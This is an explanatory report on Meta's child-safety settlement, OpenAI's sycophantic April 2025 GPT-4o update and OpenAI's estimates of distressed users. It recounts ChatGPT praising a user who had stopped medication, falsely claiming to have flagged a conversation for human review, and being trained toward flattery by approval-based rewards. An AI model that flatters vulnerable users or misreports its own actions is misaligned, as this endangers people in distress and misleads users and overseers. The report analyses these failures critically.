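Béjar told Bansal and Hendrix that the agreement needs "effectiveness obligations" and an independent measure of the harm young people experience. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) says that the auditor and the states will regularly assess whether the new features work. These assessments partly address his concern, but they do not by themselves give the states the power to make Meta achieve a better result when a feature fails. According to Gioino, the audits also last only five years, half the life of the agreement.

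### No duty to publish

Neither California's list of the settlement terms nor Bansal and Hendrix's account of them includes a requirement that Meta publish its own research. The states must keep the auditor's reports confidential, and the public will get summaries. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a group of people who have worked on platform safety, objects that parents won't see the data they need to judge whether Instagram is safe enough for their child.

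Some secrecy may be justified. Detailed reports on how Meta detects predators or false ages would help people evade the checks, and employees may speak more freely to an auditor if their words won't be published. But neither reason justifies withholding a figure such as the share of 14-year-olds who received a sexual advance in the past week. The states could have required Meta to publish a few such figures each year and kept the rest confidential.

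The judgment also forbids Meta from making further misleading statements about its safety features. Consumer-protection law already prohibited such statements, but the prohibition now has the force of a court order. However, Meta could comply by ending its reassurances and keeping its research private, which would leave parents no better informed.

The research foundation that Meta announced might fill part of the gap, since Scientific American reported that it would study teenagers' wellbeing online. But critics could not find the foundation in the agreement, and if the agreement doesn't include it, the states can't use the judgment to make Meta fund it or give it data.

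### Critics and defenders

The states mainly defend the settlement by saying they got more than they could have won in court. Weiser called the terms "well beyond what any court has ordered or is likely to order". New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, disagrees, and told Gioino that his state had won protections in court that the settlement lacks, including a ban on romantic and sexualised AI chatbot interactions with minors and stronger safeguards against adults who target children in private messages. Torrez has the better argument about private messages, where Meta's own survey had found one of its most alarming results. Weiser has a reasonable point about certainty, because Meta is challenging the New Mexico verdict, while the settlement took effect almost immediately.

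Others think Meta paid too little. The maximum payment is about 1 per cent of the company's market value, and Meta can spread it over ten years. Phillip Yannella, a privacy lawyer, told Gioino that a settlement doesn't have to be perfect to be an improvement.

EFF worries more about the states' power to enforce the content rules than about the money. Meta agreed to keep limiting what teenagers see about sex, drugs, self-harm and restricted goods, and it has previously used such policies to remove information about abortion pills. An attorney general who wanted less of that information online could now accuse Meta of breaking the agreement, and EFF argues that Meta has given up its First Amendment defence. Calvert also reports the objection that legislators could not constitutionally have imposed some of these changes. Meta accepted them voluntarily, but while facing a possible penalty the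 size of the whole company.

Meta has mixed motives for asking rivals to adopt the same rules. A teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok, so a common standard would protect children better and also protect Meta's market share. If TikTok, YouTube and Snap join, the daily limit will fall to one hour and the night block will increase to nine hours, but Meta will owe about $5 billion more. Platformer mocked the company for presenting a settlement it signed under extreme pressure as moral leadership.

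### The cases that remain

The settlement does not end the suits by individuals or the roughly 1,300 by school districts. Fortune's *A school district’s lawsuit against Meta for mental health costs* (2026) reported in May that Meta had already settled with one Kentucky district before trial. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta's attempt to stem the addiction suits would not work. The remaining plaintiffs still have the internal documents, and may get more from the September order to review 300 privilege claims. Unlike the states, they will have to prove that Meta's products injured a particular child or cost a particular school district money.

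The effects may reach AI companies sooner. King said the settlement put AI developers on notice that they would not have "5-7 years to drag out their kid/teen strategy". Days before the Oakland trial, Torrez was drafting a state law to extend child-safety protections to chatbots.

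## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, that made it so flattering that the company began withdrawing the update three days later. AI researchers call this fault sycophancy, meaning that a model seeks people's approval at the expense of honesty or of their interests. OpenAI had only just published its first study of users' attachment to ChatGPT when it released the update, whereas Meta had years of research on teenagers by the time its cases reached a jury.

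OpenAI published two explanations within a week of the release, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and the fuller *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) on 2 May. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Some spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously.

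### The argument over Replika

OpenAI's staff were arguing about emotionally vulnerable users before ChatGPT existed. In 2020, Replika, an app that let people create AI friends, was an OpenAI customer. Many users fell in love with their companions. According to Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI, when Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on social media that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts.

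Gretchen Krueger, an OpenAI employee, tested how the company's model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. In memos and on Slack, she and others argued that letting Replika use the model was risky. Other employees replied that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for "adult content". The ban covered sexual content but not the kinds of responses Krueger had tested for.

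Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She is right about the general kind of harm, since her tests showed that people in distress might confide in a chatbot and get dangerous answers. The tests are weak evidence about GPT-4o, a much later model with different training. Krueger left OpenAI in the spring of 2024, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis*, but the company would still have had the memos.

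### What the studies of March 2025 found

In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a voice mode that sighed and paused for breath. Outside testers told it "I'll miss you" when their work ended. OpenAI's safety researchers then worked with a team at the MIT Media Lab to study how ChatGPT affected users' feelings, and they published the results in March 2025.

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, compared heavy users of the voice mode with a random sample of other voice-mode users. The two groups gave broadly similar answers to a pop-up survey, which received 4,076 responses, and only a minority in either group considered ChatGPT a friend. Answering was voluntary, so the survey may have missed the people with the strongest feelings.

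The researchers also ran classifiers on more than 3 million conversations to look for signs such as loneliness, dependence and the use of pet names. Most of the roughly 6,000 heavy users studied rarely or never triggered a typical classifier. The top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would hide this group almost completely.

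The second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), was an experiment. The 981 people who completed it were instructed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and also assigned the kind of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended). Questionnaires covered four outcomes.

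| Measure | Scale | Average at first measurement | People who used ChatGPT longer each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | 2.22 | Were lonelier at the end |
| Socialising with real people | 0 to 5 | 3.23 | Socialised less |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1 to 5 | 1.45 | Were more dependent |
| Problematic (compulsive) use | 1 to 5 | 1.20 | Had more problematic use |

Emotional dependence here means distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. The last column gives results for all participants together, adjusted for their initial scores.

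On average, participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks and socialised slightly less. The researchers could not attribute either change to ChatGPT because no comparison group went without a chatbot. The holidays or the season might have caused both.

The link between heavy use and worse outcomes may not be causal, because the researchers chose the voice and topic for each person but participants decided how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might both talk to ChatGPT more and finish the month lonelier, and adjusting for loneliness on the first day would not correct for that. People who socialised less at the start did use ChatGPT slightly more. The correlation between time spent and the change in socialising was also modest, at −0.22, so time accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in that change.

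The trial has two other limits. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, but 61 per cent did not finish, and those who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed. The average participant used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day and the heaviest user for 28, whereas the people whose breakdowns later made the news often used it for hours.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that voice mode "didn't make a difference", which simplifies the result. For the same amount of use, people with either voice did slightly better than people with text on loneliness, dependence and problematic use, though these advantages faded among heavier users. This comparison may also hide a harm, because participants with the engaging voice spent 6.2 minutes a day using it, against 4.4 for text. If longer use causes harm, a voice that makes people talk longer causes some of it, and adjusting for time removes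 that part from the comparison.

The safety researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break, according to a fuller copy of the article by Hill and Valentino-DeVries. They weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and some of their colleagues had doubts about the study's size and design. Nothing came of the idea for months. Those doubts were good reasons not to announce that ChatGPT makes people lonely, but poor reasons to reject a break reminder, a small change that OpenAI could have tested on a random half of its heavy users.

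### The choice of HH

While the researchers were finishing their papers, OpenAI engineers were preparing the next update to GPT-4o. They built many versions and gave the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety to some users in A/B tests. Users preferred the answers from one version, called HH internally, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees.

OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to each new model, a step it called a "vibe check". The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, Model Behavior, disliked HH. The company rolled it out anyway on 24 and 25 April.

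Users immediately complained about the flattery. In one example, a person claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully", according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

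The company's and the employees' accounts agree on this sequence but differ on what staff had said and which version OpenAI went back to.

| | OpenAI's published accounts | Hill and Valentino-DeVries |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns before release | Some testers felt the model was "slightly off"; hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy | Model Behavior found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and created a Slack channel about sycophancy |
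| Reason for release | Good test scores, and users who tried it liked it | Performance metrics, including daily return, outweighed the team's view |
| Version restored | An earlier one with "more balanced" behaviour | GG, a March version that was also sycophantic |

The accounts of the staff's concerns may be partly compatible. OpenAI acknowledges that its employees discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and a manager could have recorded a complaint about gushing praise as a complaint about tone. But a court would treat vague unease very differently from a specific warning that the model was validating people too much. The dated messages in that Slack channel would probably show which of these the staff expressed. In June 2026, attorneys general from 42 states demanded records on sycophancy and user retention (Tech Times, *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe*, 2026). OpenAI said it would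 respond "constructively" (Condon, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, 2026).

OpenAI's decision to restore GG is more damaging to the company. GG may have been more balanced than HH but still too flattering. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost its improvements in maths, science and coding. This left hundreds of millions of people with a default model that the chief executive had called sycophantic.

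### How training on approval produces flattery

After a model has learned from a large body of text and from examples of good answers, OpenAI trains it with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, and the company scores them with several reward signals, which measure qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Which kinds score highest depends on the weight of each signal.

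Suppose a user announces a plan to spend her savings on a weak business idea. A candid answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If quality has a weight of 80 per cent and approval 20 per cent, the candid answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If the weights change to 60 and 40 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. Repeated over many prompts, training with the second set of weights teaches the model to flatter users, even if nobody asks for flattery.

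OpenAI describes something similar. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. This can't be the whole explanation, since GG was sycophantic before the April update added the ratings signal. OpenAI has not published enough technical detail to show what went wrong in March.

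OpenAI had trained the model partly to please users, and the A/B test also measured users' approval, so it was unlikely to catch the fault. The Model Behavior team's judgement was one of the few checks that didn't depend on users' approval, and the company overruled it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its published rules for its models included "don't be sycophantic" and its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. In its May account, OpenAI called the release "the wrong call" and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block future launches.

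### Nobody was searching for distress

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigations team was then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and that the company had not yet begun to check what users wrote for signs of distress or self-harm. This is probably the most important fact in their article about what OpenAI knew. It means the company could be sincere when it said it had not seen the scale of the problem, but that this was partly because it had not looked.

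OpenAI had been able to search conversations for emotional signs since late 2024, using the classifiers in the March study, without any employee reading the conversations. It also linked the labels to internal account identifiers so that researchers could follow people over time. But it built these tools to describe groups of users, and nobody was using the results to find people who needed help. OpenAI had checked the classifiers against only a small set of examples, and their five broad categories (loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence) did not include suicidal intent or delusion.

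Before release, OpenAI tested how its models answered questions about suicide, but such tests can miss what happens over weeks of conversation. In August 2025, after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over their teenage son's death, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

Users who tried to report problems themselves could also fail. ChatGPT had convinced a Toronto recruiter named Brooks that he had made a major mathematical discovery. When he realised that he hadn't, he told the chatbot he needed to report what had happened, and it replied that "multiple critical flags" had gone to OpenAI and that the conversation was "marked for human review", according to Fortune (2025). None of this was true, because ChatGPT could not file reports. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* describes how Brooks then contacted the company's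 support team directly and got several automated messages before he reached a person. A company whose chatbot falsely claims to pass on complaints will receive fewer of them than it should, and may wrongly conclude that few users have problems.

### Whether OpenAI had a duty to look

In March 2025 Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails. The writers said that ChatGPT understood them better than any human and was revealing the secrets of the universe. Altman passed the emails on and asked some senior staff to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said this put the behaviour "on our radar".

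OpenAI could reasonably have doubted each piece of evidence. The emails were weak evidence of harm because the people who wrote them were delighted, and any company with 500 million weekly users gets strange letters. The study published that month showed only a correlation, and the Model Behavior team's objection in April was a judgement about tone.

The emails described a chatbot that seemed to understand people better than anyone else did, the study found more dependence among the heaviest users, and the testers said the new version was too eager to validate people and keep them talking. Because these three sources were unconnected and suggested a similar problem, they were harder to dismiss together than separately. In drug safety, this kind of agreement is enough to open an investigation.

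An investigation would also have required few resources. If 7 users in 10,000 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI later estimated, a random sample of 100,000 users would have contained about 70. The company had just classified more than 3 million conversations. It could have written new classifiers, run them on a sample and had trained staff read the flagged conversations with users' names removed.

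OpenAI could also have compared the two groups of users in the HH test. It says its A/B tests lacked the right signals, so unlike Nora's invented company, it had no slide about suicide flags to ignore. Phang and colleagues believed that users should consent to experiments on their emotional wellbeing, which is an ethical reason for caution. But OpenAI was already experimenting on people's moods in the HH test without measuring the effect, so the need for consent would have applied to the test itself.

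OpenAI therefore had an ethical reason to investigate by the end of March, and by 2 May the case for doing so was very strong. That day, the company wrote that such behaviour could raise safety concerns about mental health and "emotional over-reliance", while it was still serving GG to everyone. It also wrote that it had not seen people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice "as much even a year ago". That may be true of the amount of use, but OpenAI had learned about the danger from the Replika dispute five years earlier.

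The legal answer is less certain. No federal statute required a chatbot company to search for distress. Federal law doesn't require companies to search even for child sexual abuse material, only to report what they find. A plaintiff in a negligence suit would have to argue that a reasonable company would have looked, and that looking would have led it to change the product in time. The emails would help by showing that the company had signs of a problem. They would also help with punitive damages in California, because Altman and Kwon knew about them and are senior enough for their knowledge to count. But knowing about odd emails falls far short of consciously disregarding people's safety.

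OpenAI has a better record than Meta on some of this, including candour. It published an unwelcome study within months, withdrew HH within days and publicly described its mistakes. But this does not explain why it left GG in place without checking how the people using it were doing.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Some of these people might have become ill anyway, and a list of cases can't show how many. OpenAI might have found out if it had searched systematically for cases in the spring and compared users of different versions.

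### "Code Orange" and the end of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in place of GPT-4o. The new model validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Stanford psychiatrists, working with the advocacy group Common Sense Media, compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns over long conversations. OpenAI also began searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm, but Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that could not keep up with the amount of material.

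Many users hated the change. They found GPT-5 cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon let paying customers choose GPT-4o again. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. He wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. An attached memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

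Growth targets are normal in business, and OpenAI could meet this one by attracting new customers without keeping anyone talking longer. The company says it aims for "healthy engagement" and tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. But HH had also done very well on daily return. In April, OpenAI could say it hadn't understood that a chatbot might score well on this measure because it flattered people. By October it knew, so "we missed it" would be a much weaker defence if the push for growth brought the flattery back.

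OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that could mean hundreds of thousands of people, and some of them protested. By June, OpenAI had made GPT-5.5 Instant the default.

Users can therefore lose more than a slightly warmer tone when a company withdraws a chatbot. People who had used GPT-4o as a companion for a year lost something they valued, and those most dependent on it probably suffered most. OpenAI had some warning of this, because the heavy users in its 2024 survey had reported slightly more distress than others when the model's voice or personality changed. Such losses are a reason to warn people and phase a model out gradually. They are also a reason to act early, since people had only a few days to grow attached to HH.

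## OpenAI's figures on distress and emotional reliance

OpenAI was not yet searching ChatGPT conversations for signs of distress when it released the HH version of GPT-4o in April 2025. Six months later, on 27 October, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the company's estimates of how many users show such signs in a given week. The post also described changes to ChatGPT's default model. It is enough to show that OpenAI knew by that date that it had many users in distress. What else the company knew depends on how reliable the estimates are.

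| What OpenAI looked for | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, at 800 million weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (including implicit signs) | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

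Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculated the numbers of people in the last column. Some users show more than one kind of sign, so adding up the rows would count them more than once. The total is between 1.2 million people, if the groups overlap as much as possible, and almost 3 million, if they don't overlap at all.

### How OpenAI made the estimates

OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing what each kind of sensitive conversation looks like and how ChatGPT should respond. Its system then flagged conversations that matched the descriptions.

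In the suicide row, the share of users counts only people who wrote something explicit about suicide, while the share of messages also includes hints. The 1.2 million therefore leaves out anyone who only hinted. Depression has no row because OpenAI considered that its work on suicide already dealt with the most acute cases.

The shares of messages give a rough idea of how much each person wrote. If the average user sent 20 messages a week (an invented figure), 800 million users would send 16 billion. Signs of attachment would appear in 4.8 million of those, or about four for each of the 1.2 million people in that row. Some of those people probably wrote one such message and others wrote hundreds, since the earlier study by OpenAI and MIT found these signs concentrated in a small group.

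More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped by writing ideal answers, rating ChatGPT's responses and advising on the general approach. OpenAI says outside experts also reviewed its definitions. Most of this effort went into judging ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI does not say that clinicians read a random sample of flagged conversations to check how many users were in danger.

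OpenAI also doesn't say how many conversations it sampled, which weeks or countries they came from, or how often its system is wrong. It did call the work an "initial analysis" and warn that the estimates might change materially. It added that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on the numbers.

### One more false alarm per thousand users

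An invented classifier shows how large that effect can be. Suppose that 0.15 per cent of users really are planning or intending suicide. The classifier recognises 90 per cent of them, which is its sensitivity. It correctly passes over 99.9 per cent of everyone else, which is its specificity. Among a million users:

- 1,500 are true cases, and the classifier flags 1,350 of them.
- 998,500 are not, and it wrongly flags about 1,000 of them.

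The classifier therefore flags about 2,350 people, or 0.235 per cent of users, and about 57 per cent of them are true cases. It wrongly flags only one safe user in a thousand, but safe users outnumber the others by more than 600 to 1, so false alarms make up the remaining 43 per cent.

If the classifier wrongly flags one more in every thousand safe users, it flags 0.335 per cent of all users, and only 40 per cent of the users it flags are in danger. Among 800 million users, that adds about 800,000 people to the count, although the number in danger stays the same.

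The same arithmetic can be run backwards from a published figure. If OpenAI simply reported the share of users its system flagged, the true share would be:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With 0.15 per cent of users flagged and a sensitivity of 90 per cent, the answer depends heavily on the specificity.

| Specificity | True share of users | People, at 800 million weekly users |
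|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 0.156% | 1.24 million |
| 99.95% | 0.111% | 890,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.056% | 445,000 |
| 99.85% | 0% | None |

OpenAI may have corrected its figures for such errors, but it doesn't say so. Without the error rates, an outsider can't tell whether the real number is close to 1.2 million, less than half of that, or higher because the system misses many true cases. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that the classifiers it used to block harmful content sometimes underestimated how severe the content was.

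The psychosis figure is the most sensitive of the three to classification errors. A classifier with a specificity of 99.9 per cent would wrongly flag about 0.1 per cent of users, more than the 0.07 per cent that OpenAI reported. OpenAI's system must therefore have a higher specificity, or OpenAI must have corrected the figure for false positives.

OpenAI would remove much of the doubt by publishing a check of the system. Clinicians could read a few thousand flagged conversations and count the true cases. Missed cases are harder to measure, because a random sample of 10,000 unflagged users in the example would include only one or two. The company would do better to draw most of that sample from conversations that the classifier almost flagged.

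### Background rates

The shares are easier to judge beside rates in the general population. Platformer, citing the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American charity, reports that 12.6 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That figure covers thoughts over a year, while OpenAI's covers explicit signs of planning or intent in a week. But if each of those young people had such thoughts in only one week of the year, 0.24 per cent of the age group would have them in an average week, which is more than OpenAI's 0.15 per cent. Many people have suicidal thoughts for much longer than a week, which would make the weekly share higher.

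Schizophrenia alone affects about 1 person in 300 worldwide, nearly five times the share of ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania. This comparison is also loose, because many people with schizophrenia have no active symptoms in a given week or don't mention them to ChatGPT.

Given the background rates, it is unreasonable to conclude that ChatGPT made the 1.2 million people suicidal, but those rates don't show that ChatGPT is harmless. If it worsened the condition of one in a hundred flagged users, that would be 12,000 people in a week, and the published share would be the same.

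There is no obvious background rate for attachment to a chatbot, but surveys have covered related behaviour and preferences. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that 12 per cent of American teenagers had used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, surveyed more than 2,000 younger pupils. According to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), two to four children in every classroom said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child. In a class of 25, that is 8 to 16 per cent. Preferring an AI is much weaker than depending on one, but a child with that preference may never type anything that a classifier would count as attachment.

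### Trends and outcomes

OpenAI's figures describe a single period, so they can't show whether the rates are rising. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* cites OpenAI's claim of more than a billion weekly users in September 2026. If the rates had stayed the same, about 1.5 million users would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. A second measurement alone would not settle whether the rates are rising, because the 200 million new users might be happier or unhappier than the old ones, and people might also confide more in a chatbot that responds better.

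A weekly figure also gives little idea of how many people are affected over a year. The yearly total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same people appear every week, to 62 million, if every week brings entirely new people. OpenAI could work out the actual total by following accounts over time, as it did in its study with MIT.

OpenAI would find it much harder to learn what happened to people afterwards. The journalist Laura Reiley lost her daughter to suicide in February 2025 and later found that her daughter had discussed suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT. Giacomazzo reports in *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role* that Reiley wants OpenAI to give researchers access to the conversations of users who have died. OpenAI responded that it continues to work with clinicians to strengthen its safeguards.

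Her proposal addresses the biggest gap in the data, because families could consent on behalf of users who have died. Researchers would also need the conversations of similar users who survived, to tell which of ChatGPT's replies were more common before a death. They would still have to account for the possibility that ChatGPT replied differently to people in greater danger.

### How well ChatGPT responded

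The harm also depends on what ChatGPT said to these people. OpenAI says its October update made responses that fell short of its standards 65 to 80 per cent less common, but it didn't publish how common they were before. If 5 per cent of responses to suicidal users had been poor, a 65 per cent reduction would leave 17,500 poor responses per million, compared with 1,750 if only 0.5 per cent had been poor.

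OpenAI published test scores, which don't measure how often ChatGPT fails in everyday use. The updated model scored 91 per cent on a test that used deliberately difficult conversations and covered more than whether it directed people to help. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reported this as an admission by OpenAI that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9 per cent of the time. So multiplying 9 per cent by 1.2 million people to get 108,000 failures a week has no basis.

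OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a technical report published the same day, gives scores for the August and October versions of the model. Each score is the share of answers that another AI model judged not to break OpenAI's policies.

| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Mental health (delusions, psychosis, mania) | 0.273 | 0.926 |
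| Intent to self-harm | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Instructions for self-harm | 0.805 | 0.890 |

The first two tests were new, so OpenAI ran them on the August version retroactively. It built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

That method of choosing cases also tends to exaggerate improvement. Suppose two models are equally good and each fails on its own random 10 per cent of prompts. If a company builds a test only from prompts that the old model failed, the old model will score 0 and the new one about 90 per cent. OpenAI's model probably did improve substantially, because the company had trained it for these situations, but the scores alone can't show by how much.

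The clinicians compared more than 1,800 responses and found that the new model gave 39 per cent fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o about psychosis, mania and similar conditions, and 42 per cent fewer about emotional reliance. On the automated tests, which compared it with the earlier GPT-5, failures fell by about 90 and 95 per cent. The improvement over GPT-4o should have been larger, since OpenAI had said in August that GPT-5 gave at least 25 per cent fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. The comparison is imperfect because the prompts may have differed, but the gap suggests that the automated tests overstated the new model's improvement or that the grader was more lenient than the clinicians.

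Clinicians also disagreed with one another. They reached the same verdict on a response 71 to 77 per cent of the time, whereas two people tossing coins would agree half the time. One of OpenAI's examples shows how hard the judgement is. A user says they would rather talk to AI than to real people, and ChatGPT gently recommends human company, then asks what makes its conversations feel easier or better. Platformer objects that this invites the user to keep talking to the chatbot and to compliment it.

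OpenAI has made these tests a standard part of its releases. It reported that GPT-5.2 scored higher on tests covering self-harm, emotional reliance and mental health, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports scores on par with or better than the previous model's in every safety category. The card also adds a test of emotional reliance for users under 18, who get stricter rules, and tests in which dangerous intent becomes clear only over a whole conversation.

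Readers can't use these scores to track change from 2025 to 2026, because OpenAI changes the prompts, policies and graders and warns against comparing scores across system cards. Most of the tests also leave out ChatGPT's additional safeguards, so they measure the model's behavior rather than what users experience. This is a sensible way to find faults in a model, but the scores don't measure how many people are in distress, and they could improve every year while that number rose.

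### Safeguards that depend on knowing about one person

In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that can alert a parent when a teenager with a linked account shows signs of acute distress. In May 2026 the company extended the idea to adults. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult user nominate one other adult, who has a week to accept. If the automated system detects talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, which OpenAI aims to do within an hour. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact gets a short message that says self-harm came up and asks them to check in, but includes nothing from the chat.

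Human reviewers screen out false alarms. Without them, 43 per cent of the alerts in the worked example would needlessly frighten a parent or friend. The classifier in that example would flag 1.88 million people a week, and at ten minutes a case, reviewing them all would take about 7,800 full-time staff. If one user in a hundred had a Trusted Contact, 78 would be enough. Making the feature optional respects people's privacy and makes human review affordable.

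The feature will miss many of the people who need it most. Nora could have nominated her sister in March, but she was asking about recipes then and had no reason to expect a crisis. Someone with nobody to nominate gets no benefit. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, so for many adults the main protection is still what ChatGPT says and the helplines it displays.

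Once a trained reviewer has read a flagged conversation and judged it dangerous, OpenAI has actual knowledge of the user's condition, and a court can examine any decision not to send an alert.

A week later, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes as short factual notes about earlier conversations. If a user says on Monday that they want to die, and on Thursday asks an apparently innocent question in a new chat, ChatGPT can use a summary of Monday's conversation to respond more carefully. A model trained for safety work writes the notes, and OpenAI says it keeps them only for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious concern.

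OpenAI says safe responses to suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39 per cent on tests spread over several conversations. It doesn't give the starting level, so the share of safe responses could have risen from 40 to 56 per cent or from 65 to 90. In over 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is good, but some notes will be wrong, and the chatbot may treat a novelist writing about suicide as suicidal herself until the note expires.

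With these notes, OpenAI's software now connects conversations for some users. A company could once say that no single conversation looked alarming and that nothing in its system connected them, but OpenAI can no longer easily argue that connecting them is impossible.

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, it added eating disorders to the subjects that can trigger an alert to parents. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute then tested the alerts. Its testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no alert came. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of such conversations. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports two alerts in total.

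OpenAI replied that the tests did not reflect its safeguards, because a link between two accounts can take hours to work and most of the tests had probably finished by then. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that none got a prompt alert, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters. OpenAI could settle the point from its logs. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who links the accounts one evening because of something their child said may get no alert that night.

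The pattern fits a system designed to avoid false alarms. Waiting for several weeks of evidence makes each alert more reliable, but it misses a teenager who is already in danger during their first conversation about suicide. The Institute gets some of its money from AI companies, including makers of products it tests, so it has no obvious financial reason to be harsh on them.

On the day of that assessment, OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. According to the report, teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day, and under 2 per cent use it for more than three hours without stopping. Nearly half of those who saw a break reminder paused or ended the chat within five minutes. OpenAI presents this as a sign that the reminders work, but it is weak evidence without a comparison group, since many people would have stopped within that time anyway.

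### What other companies publish

When OpenAI published its three percentages, no other AI company had released a real equivalent. The closest was a June 2025 study by Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. It found that 2.9 per cent of conversations with Claude were about emotional support, advice or companionship, and that companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5 per cent.

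Anthropic counted conversations, while OpenAI counted people and messages, so their figures do not show that Claude's users were twenty times as troubled as ChatGPT's. Anthropic also sorted conversations by purpose, so its 2.9 per cent includes conversations in which someone wants advice about a job interview, but would exclude one in which a person with suicidal thoughts asks only for help with an essay.

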